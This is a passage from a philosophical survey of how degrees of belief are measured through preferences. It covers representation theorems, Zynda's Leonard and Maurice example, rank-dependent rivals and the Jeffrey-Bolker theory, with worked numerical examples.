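Unless a person is indifferent between everything, at least one consequence has nonzero utility for them. If we let x be that consequence, we can cancel its utility to get c(E or F) = c(E) + c(F). Davidson and Suppes did not need full additivity because each of their gambles has only two branches.

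This result supports additivity less than it may seem to. Because the rule guarantees additivity, no preferences that fit the rule could count against additivity. If someone's confidence isn't additive, either the rule doesn't describe their preferences or the numbers in it don't measure their confidence.

Preferences bear on whether beliefs can be negative. Suppose a walker is indifferent between an umbrella for sure and sunglasses for sure, but prefers "umbrella if it rains, sunglasses otherwise" to either, and likes "sunglasses if it rains, umbrella otherwise" least. No probability function fits these preferences. If beliefs were probabilities, the walker's indifference would mean that the umbrella and the sunglasses had the same utility, and then all four options would be equally good. But the rule does fit if the umbrella has utility 1, the sunglasses have utility 0, the belief in rain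 is 1 and the belief in no rain is −1. The mixed options then have expected utilities of 1 and −1, and the two sure options both have 0.

The walker violates one of Savage's axioms, a dominance condition which requires that if someone likes x at least as much as y, replacing y with x in some event never makes an act worse for them. Replacing y with x in event E changes the act's value by c(E)(u(x) − u(y)). Replacing it in every state changes the value by the same difference in utility times the belief in the certain event. The two changes have the same sign only if the two beliefs do. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* proves that preferences which fit the rule satisfy the dominance condition exactly when the belief function doesn't take both positive and negative values.

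It is therefore meaningful to say that a person's beliefs all have the same sign, but calling that sign positive is a convention, because we can reverse the signs of belief and desire together. Hardly anyone would conclude that the walker has a negative degree of belief, because umbrellas are worth more in the rain, and a desire function with one number for each consequence can't express that.

A total of 1 is also a convention, since multiplying every belief by 100 makes the total 100. Ratios of beliefs are more than a convention, at least for people whose preferences fit only one probability function p. Uniqueness theorems often compare only probability functions, but under a fixed rule, any other belief function that fits these preferences is a multiple of p. To see why, suppose that a belief function c fits them. By the results above, c is additive and doesn't mix signs, so we can divide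 all its numbers by the one it gives the certain event, reversing the sign of desire if that number is negative. The result is a probability function that fits the preferences, so it must be p, and c must be a multiple of p. Every belief function that fits therefore has the same ratios as p. In each, for example, the cook is nine times as confident that the egg is good as that it is rotten.

### Too few preferences

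When preferences fit more than one probability function, belief and desire can seem to compensate for each other even under the ordinary rule. Suppose that someone prefers a piano to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. We are free to choose the zero point and unit of utility, so let the piano be worth 1 and nothing be worth 0. We then learn that the person is indifferent between the bicycle for sure and "piano if E, nothing otherwise". By the expected-utility rule,

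u(bicycle) = p(E) × 1 + (1 − p(E)) × 0 = p(E).

The indifference shows that the probability of E equals the utility of the bicycle, but not what either number is. Both could be 0.6, or both could be 0.7. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 makes the person both more confident of E and keener on the bicycle. This isn't a change of unit, zero point or sign, because in both cases the piano is worth 1, getting nothing is worth 0, and the probabilities add to 1.

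One more indifference removes the freedom. Suppose that the person is also indifferent between "piano if not-E, nothing otherwise" and "bicycle if E, nothing otherwise". The piano bet is worth 1 − p(E). The bicycle bet is worth p(E)u(bicycle), which is p(E)², because the two numbers are equal. So

1 − p(E) = p(E)²,

and the only solution between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The probability of E and the utility of the bicycle must both have this value. Even a strict preference would have helped. At 0.6 the piano bet is better, by 0.4 to 0.36, and at 0.7 the bicycle bet is better, by 0.49 to 0.3.

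*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* calls the information in this second indifference an *exchange rate*. A prize worth 0.618 on E is exactly as good as a prize worth 1 on not-E, so the person must be 0.618 times as confident in not-E as in E. More generally, if someone is indifferent between "x if E, otherwise y" and "z if F, otherwise y", and x and z are both better than y, then

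c(E)/c(F) = (u(z) − u(y))/(u(x) − u(y)).

Unlike Ramsey's formula for probability, this one doesn't assume the complement rule or require a sure prize exactly as good as the bet.

After the second indifference we can still record the beliefs as 61.8 and 38.2, add 5 to every utility, or reverse both signs. No further preference could rule these changes out, because the derivations hold for every act anyone could construct. The change from 0.6 to 0.7, however, preserved only the comparisons we had asked about, and was possible only because of a gap in the data.

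Even a person's complete ranking of the available acts may not determine their exact probabilities and utilities. With two states and three prizes, there are only nine possible acts. If the probability of E is 0.6 and the bicycle is worth 0.5, the acts have the values 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1. Because there are no ties, small enough changes to the probability and the bicycle's value preserve the order. Raising them to 0.61 and 0.51, for example, increases the ratio of belief in E to belief in not-E from 1.5 to about 1.56. The exact ratio therefore isn't meaningful for this person. A realist can say that the person has a definite degree of confidence which nine acts are too few to reveal. It is harder to see what a constructivist could mean by this, unless they appeal to how the person would rank further acts.

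To close such gaps, *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* assumes that there are enough prizes, at suitable distances in value, to give an exchange rate between any two states that the person takes seriously. This assumption is stronger than necessary. It implies that each state's probability is a whole-number multiple of the smallest one, but in the piano example two indifferences determined both probabilities, even though 0.618 is about 1.62 times 0.382.

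### Joyce's interval scale for belief

Joyce has proposed that the zero point of belief is as arbitrary as that of desire. The proposal grew out of a debate about his accuracy argument for the laws of probability. He treats a degree of belief as an estimate of a truth-value, where truths count as 1 and falsehoods as 0, and argues that for any beliefs that break the laws, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth however things turn out. Colin Howson objected in *What probability probably isn't* (2015) that this argument depends on an implausible and unsupported assumption. Joyce's reply, *The value of truth* (2015), takes the supposed assumption to be that 1 and 0 are the privileged numbers for truth and falsehood. It restates the laws of probability and the rule for calculating expectations so that they don't depend on this choice.

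Suppose we code truth as 212 and falsehood as 32, the boiling and freezing points of water in Fahrenheit. The cook's estimate for "the egg is good" changes from 0.9 to 0.9 × 212 + 0.1 × 32 = 194, and the estimate for "the egg is rotten" changes from 0.1 to 50. These numbers break the usual additivity law, since 194 and 50 add to 244 but the certain event has a value of only 212. However, Joyce had already given a version of the law that they satisfy. For any X and Y, the beliefs in "X or Y" and "X and Y" must have the same sum as the beliefs in X and Y. Here "good or rotten" is certain and "good and rotten" is impossible, so their values are 212 and 32, which also add to 244.

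On the new scale, the cook's confidence in a good egg is only 3.88 times the confidence in a rotten one. The distances above the impossible event are 194 − 32 = 162 and 50 − 32 = 18, however, and their ratio is still 9. According to *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Joyce holds that, with a slight reformulation of the expected-utility rule, probabilities represent confidence on an interval scale. Ratios of differences in confidence are then meaningful, but plain ratios are not. One rule that works with any such scale b multiplies each utility by

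(b(E) − b(impossible)) / (b(certain) − b(impossible)).

For the cook, this turns 194 and 50 back into 0.9 and 0.1, so all preferences stay the same.

The proposal is consistent, but it doesn't make ratios of belief meaningless under the ordinary rule. If we put 194 and 50 directly into that rule, the bowl scores 1,940 and the saucer 2,096, which puts them in the wrong order. Joyce's zero point can move only because the new rule subtracts it. We could likewise start every ruler at 32 and subtract 32 in every formula, and one plank could still be twice as long as another.

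Belief also remains unlike desire in having a natural floor, the impossible event. We can identify this floor from preferences, because changing what an act yields in an impossible event never makes the act better or worse. "Nine times as confident" then means "nine times as far above the floor". The expected-utility rule doesn't single out any consequence as a floor for desire.

Elliott argues in *Comparativism and the Measurement of Belief* that ratio information depends on the thing measured and not on our choice of numbers. Saying that one plank is five times as long as another means that it is as long as five copies of the other laid end to end. If we measure in schmetres, where *n* metres is 2ⁿ schmetres, the longer plank's number is the fifth power of the shorter plank's, but the fact about their lengths is the same. Likewise, Joyce's scale expresses the cook's confidence in a different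 notation, but the fact behind the 9 stays the same.

### Meaning within the whole system

Rewriting the rule can reverse the order of a person's beliefs as well as move their zero point. Anti-probabilities put the cook's beliefs in reverse order, and a rule that first subtracts each of them from 1 gives exactly the same preferences. A rule can undo any change to the belief function, as long as the change never gives two different degrees of belief the same number. Almost nothing is therefore common to every suitable pairing of a belief function and a rule. Counting only what they share as real would exclude even the order of a person's beliefs, although Zynda considered a view of this kind on which only that order is real.

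Belief still has meaningful content, because under the ordinary rule changing a probability can change choices even when the order of beliefs stays the same. For example, E is more likely than not-E at a probability of either 0.6 or 0.7, but the two probabilities led to opposite preferences between the piano and bicycle bets.

For Elliott, whether two belief functions represent the same thing depends on how each is used, not on what their numbers have in common. He illustrates this with Hooke's law, under which the force needed to stretch a spring equals its stiffness times the distance stretched. If the stiffness is 5 newtons per metre, a stretch of 2 metres takes 10 newtons. If we measure distance in schmetres instead, *d* metres becomes 2ᵈ schmetres. No stretch at all becomes 1, so the old formula wrongly implies that an unstretched spring needs a force of 5 newtons. We can correct this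 by also recording a force of *n* newtons as 2ⁿ and rewriting the law so that force equals distance raised to the power of stiffness. A stretch of 2 metres is then 4 schmetres, and 4⁵ = 1,024 = 2¹⁰, which stands for 10 newtons as before. The rewritten law describes the same connection between force and distance as the original.

In decision theory, the expected-utility rule connects belief and desire with preference. Under this rule, if someone is three times as confident of rain as of no rain, gaining one unit of utility if it rains makes up for losing three if it doesn't. This exchange rate requires the person to want some things more than others, but it doesn't depend on what those things are. A cook who collects frying pans and a pianist who has no use for them can both have the same three-to-one rate. We can then say that they are equally confident of rain without comparing how strongly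 they want things.

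## Changing the belief function and the decision rule together

If two people both follow the expected-utility rule and share a rich enough set of preferences, they must have the same probabilities, apart from the choice of unit and sign. When they follow different rules, their numbers for belief can differ much more, even if they agree about every choice. Zynda illustrates this with two characters, Leonard and Maurice.

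### Leonard and Maurice

Leonard has a probability function p and a desire function u, and he ranks acts by expected utility. Maurice has the same desire function, but his belief function is a set of rankings b, which run from 1 for the impossible event to 10 for the certain event. For every event E,

b(E) = 9p(E) + 1.

Suppose someone is about to roll a fair die. Leonard gives each face a probability of ⅙ and "even" a probability of ½. Maurice ranks each face at 9 × ⅙ + 1 = 2.5 and "even" at 9 × ½ + 1 = 5.5. His rankings don't add, because those of the three even faces sum to 7.5, not 5.5. Instead, his ranking of "E or F", for mutually exclusive events, is b(E) + b(F) − 1. "Two or four" therefore gets 2.5 + 2.5 − 1 = 4, and including six gives 4 + 2.5 − 1 = 5.5.

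Maurice's decision rule is different too. Take an act f that yields x₁ if E₁ happens, x₂ if E₂ happens, and so on. For each event, Maurice multiplies its ranking by the utility of the consequence and then subtracts that utility once:

V(f) = [b(E₁)u(x₁) − u(x₁)] + [b(E₂)u(x₂) − u(x₂)] + …

Each bracket equals (b(E) − 1)u(x), and b(E) − 1 is 9p(E). The total is therefore 9 times the expected utility Leonard calculates, so both men rank all acts in the same order. The derivation covers every act anyone could describe, so no further choice would distinguish the two men. In the piano example, by contrast, the probability could move from 0.6 to 0.7 because of a gap in the data.

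Maurice subtracts the utility so that a prize's value doesn't depend on how we list the events. Suppose he gets a prize worth 1 whatever the result of a die roll. We can list the result as one certain event, as "even" and "odd", or as six faces. If Maurice only multiplied each ranking by the utility and added the results, the prize would come to 10, 11 or 15, because each ranking includes an extra 1. Subtracting the utility once for each event removes these extras, so the prize comes to 9 in all three cases.

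Maurice's rankings and his rule work only as a pair. Suppose one bet is worth 7 if the roll is even, another is worth 5 if it is even, and both are worth 0 otherwise. Leonard values them at 3.5 and 2.5, and Maurice at 31.5 and 22.5. If we put Leonard's probabilities into Maurice's rule, the better bet gets ½ × 7 − 7 = −3.5 and the worse one gets ½ × 5 − 5 = −2.5, which reverses their order. Putting Maurice's rankings into Leonard's rule can also produce the wrong order. A bet worth 5.6 on "even" then scores 5.5 × 5.6 = 30.8, which is higher than the 10 × 3 = 30 for a sure prize worth 3, although the bet's expected utility is 2.8.

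### The general recipe

The numbers 9 and 1 have no special importance. Elliott describes a recipe that works for any one-to-one transformation φ, meaning one that never turns two different probabilities into the same number. We replace each probability p(E) with c(E) = φ(p(E)), and write a rule that reverses the transformation before multiplying by utility:

V(f) = φ⁻¹(c(E₁))·u(x₁) + φ⁻¹(c(E₂))·u(x₂) + …

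Since φ⁻¹(c(E)) is p(E), V(f) is the expected utility of f. We can then rewrite the totals in any way that keeps their order. In Maurice's case, reversing the transformation means subtracting 1 and dividing by 9. His own formula leaves out the division, which makes every total nine times as large.

The new rule can look very different from the old one. Suppose we replace each probability p with 10 raised to the power p. The impossible event gets 1, each face of the die gets about 1.47, "even" gets about 3.16, and the certain event gets 10. To combine exclusive events we now multiply, since 1.47 × 1.47 × 1.47 is about 3.16. The matching rule raises each belief to the power of the utility and multiplies the results:

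V(f) = c(E₁)^u(x₁) × c(E₂)^u(x₂) × …

Each factor is 10 to the power p(E)u(x). Multiplying powers of 10 adds their exponents, so the product is 10 to the power EU(f). A larger exponent gives a larger power of 10, so the product ranks acts in the same order as expected utility. The bets worth 7 and 5 on "even" score about 3,162 and 316.

Another version of the recipe uses a rule that decision theorists have proposed for independent reasons. In *rank-dependent* theories, a risk function r represents the weight a person gives to the chance of doing better than the worst result. To evaluate an act, we start with the utility of its worst possible consequence. For each step up to a better consequence, we add the increase in utility multiplied by r(c(E)), where E is the event of getting a consequence at least that good. If beliefs are probabilities and r(x) = x, this is the expected-utility rule.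 A cautious person might have r(½) = ¼, so that an even chance of a gain in utility counts for only a quarter of that gain.

Now suppose a third character, whom we can call Nora, has the belief function p² and the risk function r(x) = √x. The root undoes the square, so r(c(E)) is p(E), and Nora's preferences are exactly Leonard's. For example, take an act that yields 12 on a six, 6 on a four or five, and 0 otherwise. Leonard's expected utility is ⅙ × 12 + ⅓ × 6 = 4. Nora starts at 0 and adds two steps:

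- From 0 to 6: her belief in "four, five or six" is ¼, and its root is ½, so she adds ½ × 6 = 3.
- From 6 to 12: her belief in a six is 1/36, and its root is ⅙, so she adds ⅙ × 6 = 1.

Her total is also 4. If we take this description at face value, Nora is less confident than Leonard of every uncertain event but more willing to take chances. If she kept her beliefs and lost her taste for risk, she would value the bet that pays a prize worth 7 on "even" at only ¼ × 7 = 1.75, so she would prefer a sure prize worth 2.

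| Belief function | A six | Even | Certain | Rule | 7 if even | 5 if even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | ⅙ | ½ | 1 | expected utility | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 9p + 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 10 | Maurice's | 31.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 to the power p | 1.47 | 3.16 | 10 | multiplicative | 3,162 | 316 |
| p² | 1/36 | ¼ | 1 | rank-dependent, r(x) = √x | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Insisting that the belief function obey the laws of probability would exclude all the alternatives in the table, but not every rival. Elliott points out that with finitely many states, the belief function in a rank-dependent rival can sometimes obey those laws too. The piano example has only two states. Under the expected-utility rule, the two indifferences fixed the probability of E at 0.618. With a risk function r, it could instead be 0.7, with 0.3 for not-E, provided that r(0.7) = 0.618 and r(0.3) = 0.382. These probabilities add to 1 and leave all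 the preferences the same.

None of these changes alters the desire function. If the value of a consequence can also vary with the state, the belief function can be changed even more freely.

### What the argument for probabilism assumes

Zynda uses Maurice to test a well-known argument for *probabilism*, the thesis that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. The argument has three premises:

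1. A rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory.
2. If someone's preferences satisfy those axioms, we can represent the person as having degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability.
3. If we can represent someone in this way, the person really has those degrees of belief.

It follows that rational people have degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. A representation theorem proves the second premise. Maurice's case challenges the third, which Zynda calls the *Reality Condition*. Maurice's preferences satisfy the axioms because Leonard's do, and we can represent him with p for the same reason. But in the story, his degrees of belief are b, which isn't a probability function.

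The uniqueness part of the theorem can't save the premise. It shows that only one probability function fits Maurice's preferences under the expected-utility rule, but he has neither a probability function nor that rule. We can also represent Leonard with Maurice's rankings. If being representable as having certain beliefs were enough for having them, Leonard would believe "even" both to degree ½ and to degree 5.5. A defender of the Reality Condition must therefore either explain why the probabilistic representation takes priority or show that the two representations describe the same beliefs.

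Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, attack much the same premise, which they call Representation Accuracy. They observe that we can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but that this doesn't make it one. In another example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves Holmes's preferences unchanged. The theorem still assigns Holmes his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

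One could object that such a Holmes is impossible, because preferences must somehow result from beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this adds an assumption the theorem doesn't contain. The example of Maurice doesn't depend on this reply, because his preferences do result from his beliefs and desires, just not by the expected-utility rule. To exclude him, one has to assume not only that beliefs and desires produce preferences, but also how they do so.

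Meacham and Weisberg also ask whether the premise is meant to be empirical or true by definition. If it is empirical, it lacks support, because people often violate the axioms and we have no evidence about the minds of those who never do. If it is true by definition, because "degree of belief" just means the number the theorem assigns, nobody with degrees of belief could break the laws of probability. Probabilism would then be trivial and would give no guidance on how to form the beliefs we actually have.

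A more modest conclusion is that rational people act *as if* they had probabilities and maximised expected utility. Maurice acts this way, so he is not a counterexample. But as Meacham and Weisberg point out, this conclusion only restates the assumption that rational preferences satisfy the axioms.

The philosopher David Christensen proposed replacing the Reality Condition with a requirement that you rationally ought to prefer staking a desirable prize on whichever of two events you are more confident in. He argued that when a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, only probabilistic beliefs can meet this requirement. But Maurice meets it too, since he ranks "even" above "six" and would rather bet on "even". Meacham and Weisberg's own counterexample is the function 1/(1 − p) − 2, with infinity for the certain event. It gives −1 to the impossible event, −0.8 to a six and 0 to "even". These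 numbers break every law of probability, but they meet Christensen's requirement because they put events in the right order.

### Whether Maurice only uses another scale

The most natural reply is that Maurice doesn't differ from Leonard. On this view, the formula 9p + 1 only changes the scale, so Leonard's ½ and Maurice's 5.5 describe the same confidence, just as 10 °C and 50 °F describe the same temperature. If so, Maurice has the beliefs that p represents, and he is no exception to the Reality Condition.

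The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports part of this reply. It observes that it is hard to say why believing something to degree 7 would be irrational until we know what that would mean, and suggests that it is natural to think of the range from 0 to 1 as a convention of representation. Joyce's restatement of the laws in *The value of truth* helps with additivity. For two faces of the die, E and F, Maurice ranks "E or F" at 4 and "E and F" at 1. These add up to 5, as do his rankings of 2.5 for each face, so he satisfies the restated law. His rankings break the usual law only because it assumes that the impossible event gets 0.

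Hájek rejected the reply in *Arguments for—or Against—Probabilism?* (2008). His answer, which he called "perhaps flat-footed", was that the standard laws of probability define probabilism, and a function that isn't additive isn't a probability function. He thought that anyone who wants to count transformed functions with transformed rules as probabilistic should state probabilism in those broader terms.

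This shows that b isn't a probability function, which was never disputed, but not that p fails to represent Maurice's beliefs. As Elliott argues, the laws of probability apply to functions, and a person's beliefs are not functions. Probabilism is better understood as the claim that some probability function accurately represents a rational person's beliefs. Another function could then represent them too, unless only one numerical representation can be correct. Hájek's answer therefore depends on the assumption that only one can be correct, which the scale reply rejects.

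The scale reply still needs more than the fact that Leonard and Maurice have the same preferences, because Nora has them too. If matching preferences were enough, being half confident of "even" and neutral about risk would be the same as being a quarter confident and fond of risk. A constructivist can accept this, but a realist would normally regard these as different states of mind that happen to lead to the same choices. Elliott, for example, treats Maurice's numbers, but not Nora's, as a new notation for Leonard's beliefs.

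The story of Maurice leaves out the details that would settle whether his degrees of belief really differ from Leonard's. Suppose he calls himself "5.5 out of 10" confident exactly when Leonard says "fifty-fifty", and the same evidence, surprises and doubts go with both reports. It is then hard to see in what sense their degrees of belief would differ. The numbers b and the rule for using them don't by themselves describe a difference in belief.

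Nora is therefore a better counterexample to the Reality Condition than Maurice. Her story includes a difference in confidence and an opposite difference in attitude to risk, and we understand both from ordinary life. Someone who fits the version of the piano example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 does have beliefs that obey the laws of probability, so the example doesn't refute probabilism, but the theorem wrongly assigns that person a probability of 0.618.

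### Whether simplicity favours probabilities

Another reply accepts that Leonard and Maurice differ and appeals to simplicity. If two hypotheses explain someone's preferences equally well, we should prefer the simpler one, and Maurice's system is awkward. Its awkwardness is plainest in *conditional belief*, the confidence someone has in A on the supposition that B is true. Leonard's formula is

p(A given B) = p(A and B) / p(B).

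His confidence in a two, supposing the roll is even, is therefore ⅙ divided by ½, or ⅓. To get the matching number for Maurice, we turn his rankings back into probabilities, divide, and convert the result:

b(A given B) = 9 × (b(A and B) − 1) / (b(B) − 1) + 1.

For the same case this gives 9 × 1.5/4.5 + 1 = 4, which is Maurice's counterpart of ⅓. Maurice also needs a correction in his law for exclusive events and another in his decision rule, whereas Leonard needs neither.

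This is a good reason to write decision theory with probabilities, but what else it shows depends on whether the two men really differ. If Maurice only uses another scale, the simpler theory is just written in a more convenient notation. For example, the pressure of a gas in a sealed container is proportional to its temperature in kelvins. If we measure in Celsius, we first have to add about 273. Kelvins are therefore more convenient for the gas law, but a Celsius thermometer can be just as accurate.

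If Leonard and Maurice have different beliefs, simplicity could be evidence about which of them a person resembles, but weak evidence if we know only the person's preferences. The shortest formula may not describe the easiest process for a brain, and people may not calculate with either formula. Simplicity is a stronger reason to doubt that someone is like Nora, because her risk function and the squaring of her beliefs cancel each other out completely. Without other evidence, we have little reason to suppose that someone has both features. Nora could provide such evidence, for example, by sincerely saying that she doubted the die would land on an even number and enjoyed taking the chance.

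Even strong evidence of this kind wouldn't restore the original argument, which was meant to show that every rational person has probabilistic beliefs. Simplicity might make it likely that most people with Leonard's preferences have his beliefs, but someone like Maurice could still exist, and he wouldn't be irrational for correctly using a clumsy formula. To rule him out, a defender of probabilism would have to argue that rational beliefs must have the simpler form, and a representation theorem gives no reason to think so.

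### Zynda's conclusion

Zynda concludes that representation theorems support probabilism only if one of three further conditions holds. The first is that we take degrees of belief to be only a way of describing preferences. The second is that we take them to be purely qualitative, so that the numbers describe nothing real beyond relations such as being more confident in one event than in another. The third is that other considerations, such as simplicity, show that the probabilistic representation is the only true one.

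Zynda's own position combines the first two ideas. In his terms it is a weak realism, on which only what the rival belief functions share can be real. Leonard and Maurice are both more confident of "even" than of a six, so that comparison can be real, but the numbers ½ and 5.5 cannot. Zynda adds the philosopher Patrick Maher's view that attributing probabilities and utilities to someone is "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". We may then use Leonard's numbers to describe Maurice because they are convenient, without supposing that they are in Maurice's head. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, reaches a similar view of the numbers but takes the comparisons to be psychologically real and independent of preference.

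Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves too little of belief. If only the order is real, they argue, we can't say that someone is *much* more confident in one thing than in another, or that one person is more confident of something than another person is. These differences seem to explain things such as how long a choice takes. You need no time to decide whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Deciding whether to stake it on Bush or on Dick Cheney being an alien might take longer, presumably because your degrees of belief are closer together.

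The objection is strong against an order that covers only a few events, but weaker against a rich one. In Savage's construction, comparisons with sequences of coin tosses are enough to fix every probability. Leonard and Maurice are both as confident of "even" as of "one, two or three", and equally confident of each face. Someone who accepts only comparisons can therefore say that both are three times as confident of "even" as of a six, meaning that "even" consists of three possibilities, each as likely as a six. Comparing different people's confidence requires a further assumption, such as that both regard the coin as fair.

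On Zynda's view, probabilism has to become a claim about how a person ranks events by confidence. Meacham and Weisberg state the requirements, which go back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti and closely resemble the conditions that Savage's axioms place on comparative confidence. The certain event ranks above the impossible one, no event ranks outside these limits, and if two events are each incompatible with a third, adding the third to both doesn't change how they rank against each other.

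Leonard, Maurice and Nora all meet these requirements, which still exclude some rival theories of rational belief. But Meacham and Weisberg doubt that we need a representation theorem to defend these requirements. The requirements are more plausible than the preference axioms from which the argument would derive them, so someone who doubted the requirements would have even more reason to doubt the axioms.

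## Jeffrey's theory, where probability and desirability change together

Because Jeffrey defines probability and desirability over the same propositions, the two functions can change together while the rule that connects them stays fixed. One of two equally likely propositions can then become three times as likely as the other without changing any preference.

### Ranking propositions as news

The *desirability* of a proposition, in Jeffrey's sense, is how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. Suppose an applicant is waiting to hear about a job. She thinks four results equally likely and gives them these desirabilities:

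- permanent job: 1.5
- temporary job: 0.5
- rejection with an invitation to reapply: −0.5
- flat rejection: −1.5

There are two equally likely ways for her to get an offer, so the desirability of an offer is the average of 1.5 and 0.5, which is 1. The desirability of a rejection is −1. In general, if P is probability, V is desirability, and X and Y can't both be true, then

V(X or Y) = (P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y)).

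The same rule applies at every level of detail. One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. But as Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, a swimmer might get cramp and drown. How much someone wants the swim therefore depends on how likely they think cramp and drowning are. Jeffrey's theory has no bottom level of consequences whose value is independent of belief.

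In Jeffrey's theory, acts are propositions too. In *Frameworks for preference* (1974), he treats people as part of nature and preference as a ranking of events, some of which are acts. In Savage's theory, people must also rank gambles that could never happen, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather, whereas in Jeffrey's they keep their actual beliefs about what leads to what. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this his theory's main advantage.

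An act can be good news, however, without being the best choice. Suppose you and a twin who thinks much as you do must each act nicely or nastily. You get 5 if you are both nice, 1 if you are both nasty, 7 if only you are nasty and 0 if only you are nice. Learning that you will act nicely is good news, because your twin will probably do the same. Yet you get more by being nasty, whatever your twin does. Broome concludes that Jeffrey's theory may fail as a theory of decision but still works as a theory of how good things are. The preferences discussed below are rankings of how welcome each piece of news would be.

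### Averaging and impartiality

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out when a ranking of propositions has a representation of this kind. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) presents the result for philosophers. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and every proposition must divide into more specific ones. Two further conditions are specific to the theory.

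*Averaging* means that if X and Y can't both be true, "X or Y" ranks between them, or equal to both if they rank equally. For example, "an offer or a flat rejection" is worse news than an offer but better news than a flat rejection.

*Impartiality* concerns a test for comparing probabilities. Suppose that a rejection could come by letter or by phone, and that both have a desirability of −1. We combine each with an offer and ask which combination is better news. If the probability of a letter is 0.4 and that of a call is 0.1, the results are

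- offer or rejection by letter: (0.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 1)/0.9 = 0.11
- offer or rejection by phone: (0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 1)/0.6 = 0.67

The letter and the call are equally bad news, so the letter must lower the value more because it is more likely. If the two combinations were equally good, the letter and the call would have to be equally likely. Impartiality requires that if two equally desirable propositions pass this test for equal probability with one added proposition, they pass it with any other.

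Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we can explain impartiality only by assuming the averaging formula that the axioms are supposed to yield. He adds that Savage's axiom about the choice of prize has the same defect. For the meaning of belief, it matters more that the test compares only equally desirable propositions. If the phone call were worse news than the letter, a low value for "offer or phone call" could reflect either how probable the call is or how unpleasant it is.

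### The uniqueness result

If P and V represent a ranking, then so do

P′ = P·(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d),

provided that ad − bc is positive, cV + d is positive for every possible proposition, and cV(T) + d = 1 for the certain proposition T. Bolker proved that every other representation of the ranking has this form.

If c is 0, then d must be 1, so probability stays the same and desirability changes only its unit and zero point, as in Savage's theory. If c is not 0, probability changes too. For the applicant, V(T) is 0, so we can take a = 1, b = 0, c = ½ and d = 1. This multiplies the probability of each proposition by 1 + V/2 and divides its desirability by the same number.

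| Proposition | P | V | P·V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | ½ | 1 | ½ | ¾ | ⅔ |
| Rejection | ½ | −1 | −½ | ¼ | −2 |
| Permanent job | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.86 |
| Temporary job | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.40 |
| Rejection, may reapply | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Flat rejection | 0.25 | −1.5 | −0.375 | 0.0625 | −6 |

We can call P and V the even description of the applicant, and P′ and V′ the hopeful one. An offer and a rejection are equally likely on the even description. On the hopeful one, an offer is three times as likely as a rejection, but a rejection would hurt much more. Both descriptions use the same averaging formula and the ordinary laws of probability, whereas Maurice's rankings required a new decision rule.

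The two descriptions rank every combination of results in the same order, as they do the individual results in the table. For example, the even description gives "temporary job or flat rejection" a desirability of (0.125 − 0.375)/0.5 = −0.5, the same as a rejection that invites her to reapply. The hopeful description gives it (0.125 − 0.375)/0.375 = −0.67, again the same as that rejection.

To see why this works in general, note that P·V adds over incompatible propositions, just as P does. P′ is c times P·V plus d times P, so it adds too. The new product, P′·V′, is a times P·V plus b times P, so it also adds, and the averaging formula therefore still holds. As for the order, a little algebra gives

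V′(X) − V′(Y) = (ad − bc)(V(X) − V(Y)) / ((cV(X) + d)(cV(Y) + d)).

Everything on the right except V(X) − V(Y) is positive, so X is better than Y on the new scale exactly when it was better on the old one.

Some facts about probability are the same on both descriptions. Switching descriptions multiplies the probabilities of equally desirable propositions by the same number, so a rejection by letter remains four times as likely as one by phone. Propositions as desirable as T keep their exact probabilities. If the applicant doesn't care how a certain coin lands, heads has a probability of ½ on both descriptions. But other probabilities can change, and so can their order. With c = −½, the probability of an offer falls to ¼. If the desirability of all the applicant's possible news is in the range from −1.5 to 1.5, c can take any value between −⅔ and ⅔, and the probability of an offer can be anything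 between ⅙ and ⅚.

Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, describe the pattern as a balance between optimism and contentment. When the probabilities are more optimistic, improvements near the top of the desire function matter less compared with improvements near the bottom. The three steps up from a flat rejection to a permanent job are each worth 1 on the even description, but 5.33, 1.07 and 0.46 on the hopeful one.

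### Why unlimited desirabilities remove the freedom

The condition that cV + d is positive keeps every probability above zero. If V(T) = 0 and d = 1, then 1 + cV must be positive for every proposition. The possible values of c therefore depend on the best and worst things the applicant can imagine.

Suppose that a flat rejection could, very improbably, lead to ruin, with a desirability of −100, although the average for a flat rejection stays at −1.5. Then c must be below 0.01, and the probability of an offer can't exceed 0.505. If a permanent job could also, very improbably, lead to a triumph with a desirability of 100, c must be above −0.01, and the probability of an offer can't fall below 0.495. If desirabilities have no limit in either direction, any c other than 0 would give some proposition a negative probability, so P is the only probability function left.

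Some freedom remains if desirabilities are limited in even one direction. If nothing is worse than −m, c can take any value between 0 and 1/m, and if nothing is better than m, it can take any value between −1/m and 0. The freedom therefore disappears exactly when desirabilities are unlimited both above and below. Broome notes that a permitted transformation can always turn a desirability function that is unlimited in only one direction into one that is limited in both.

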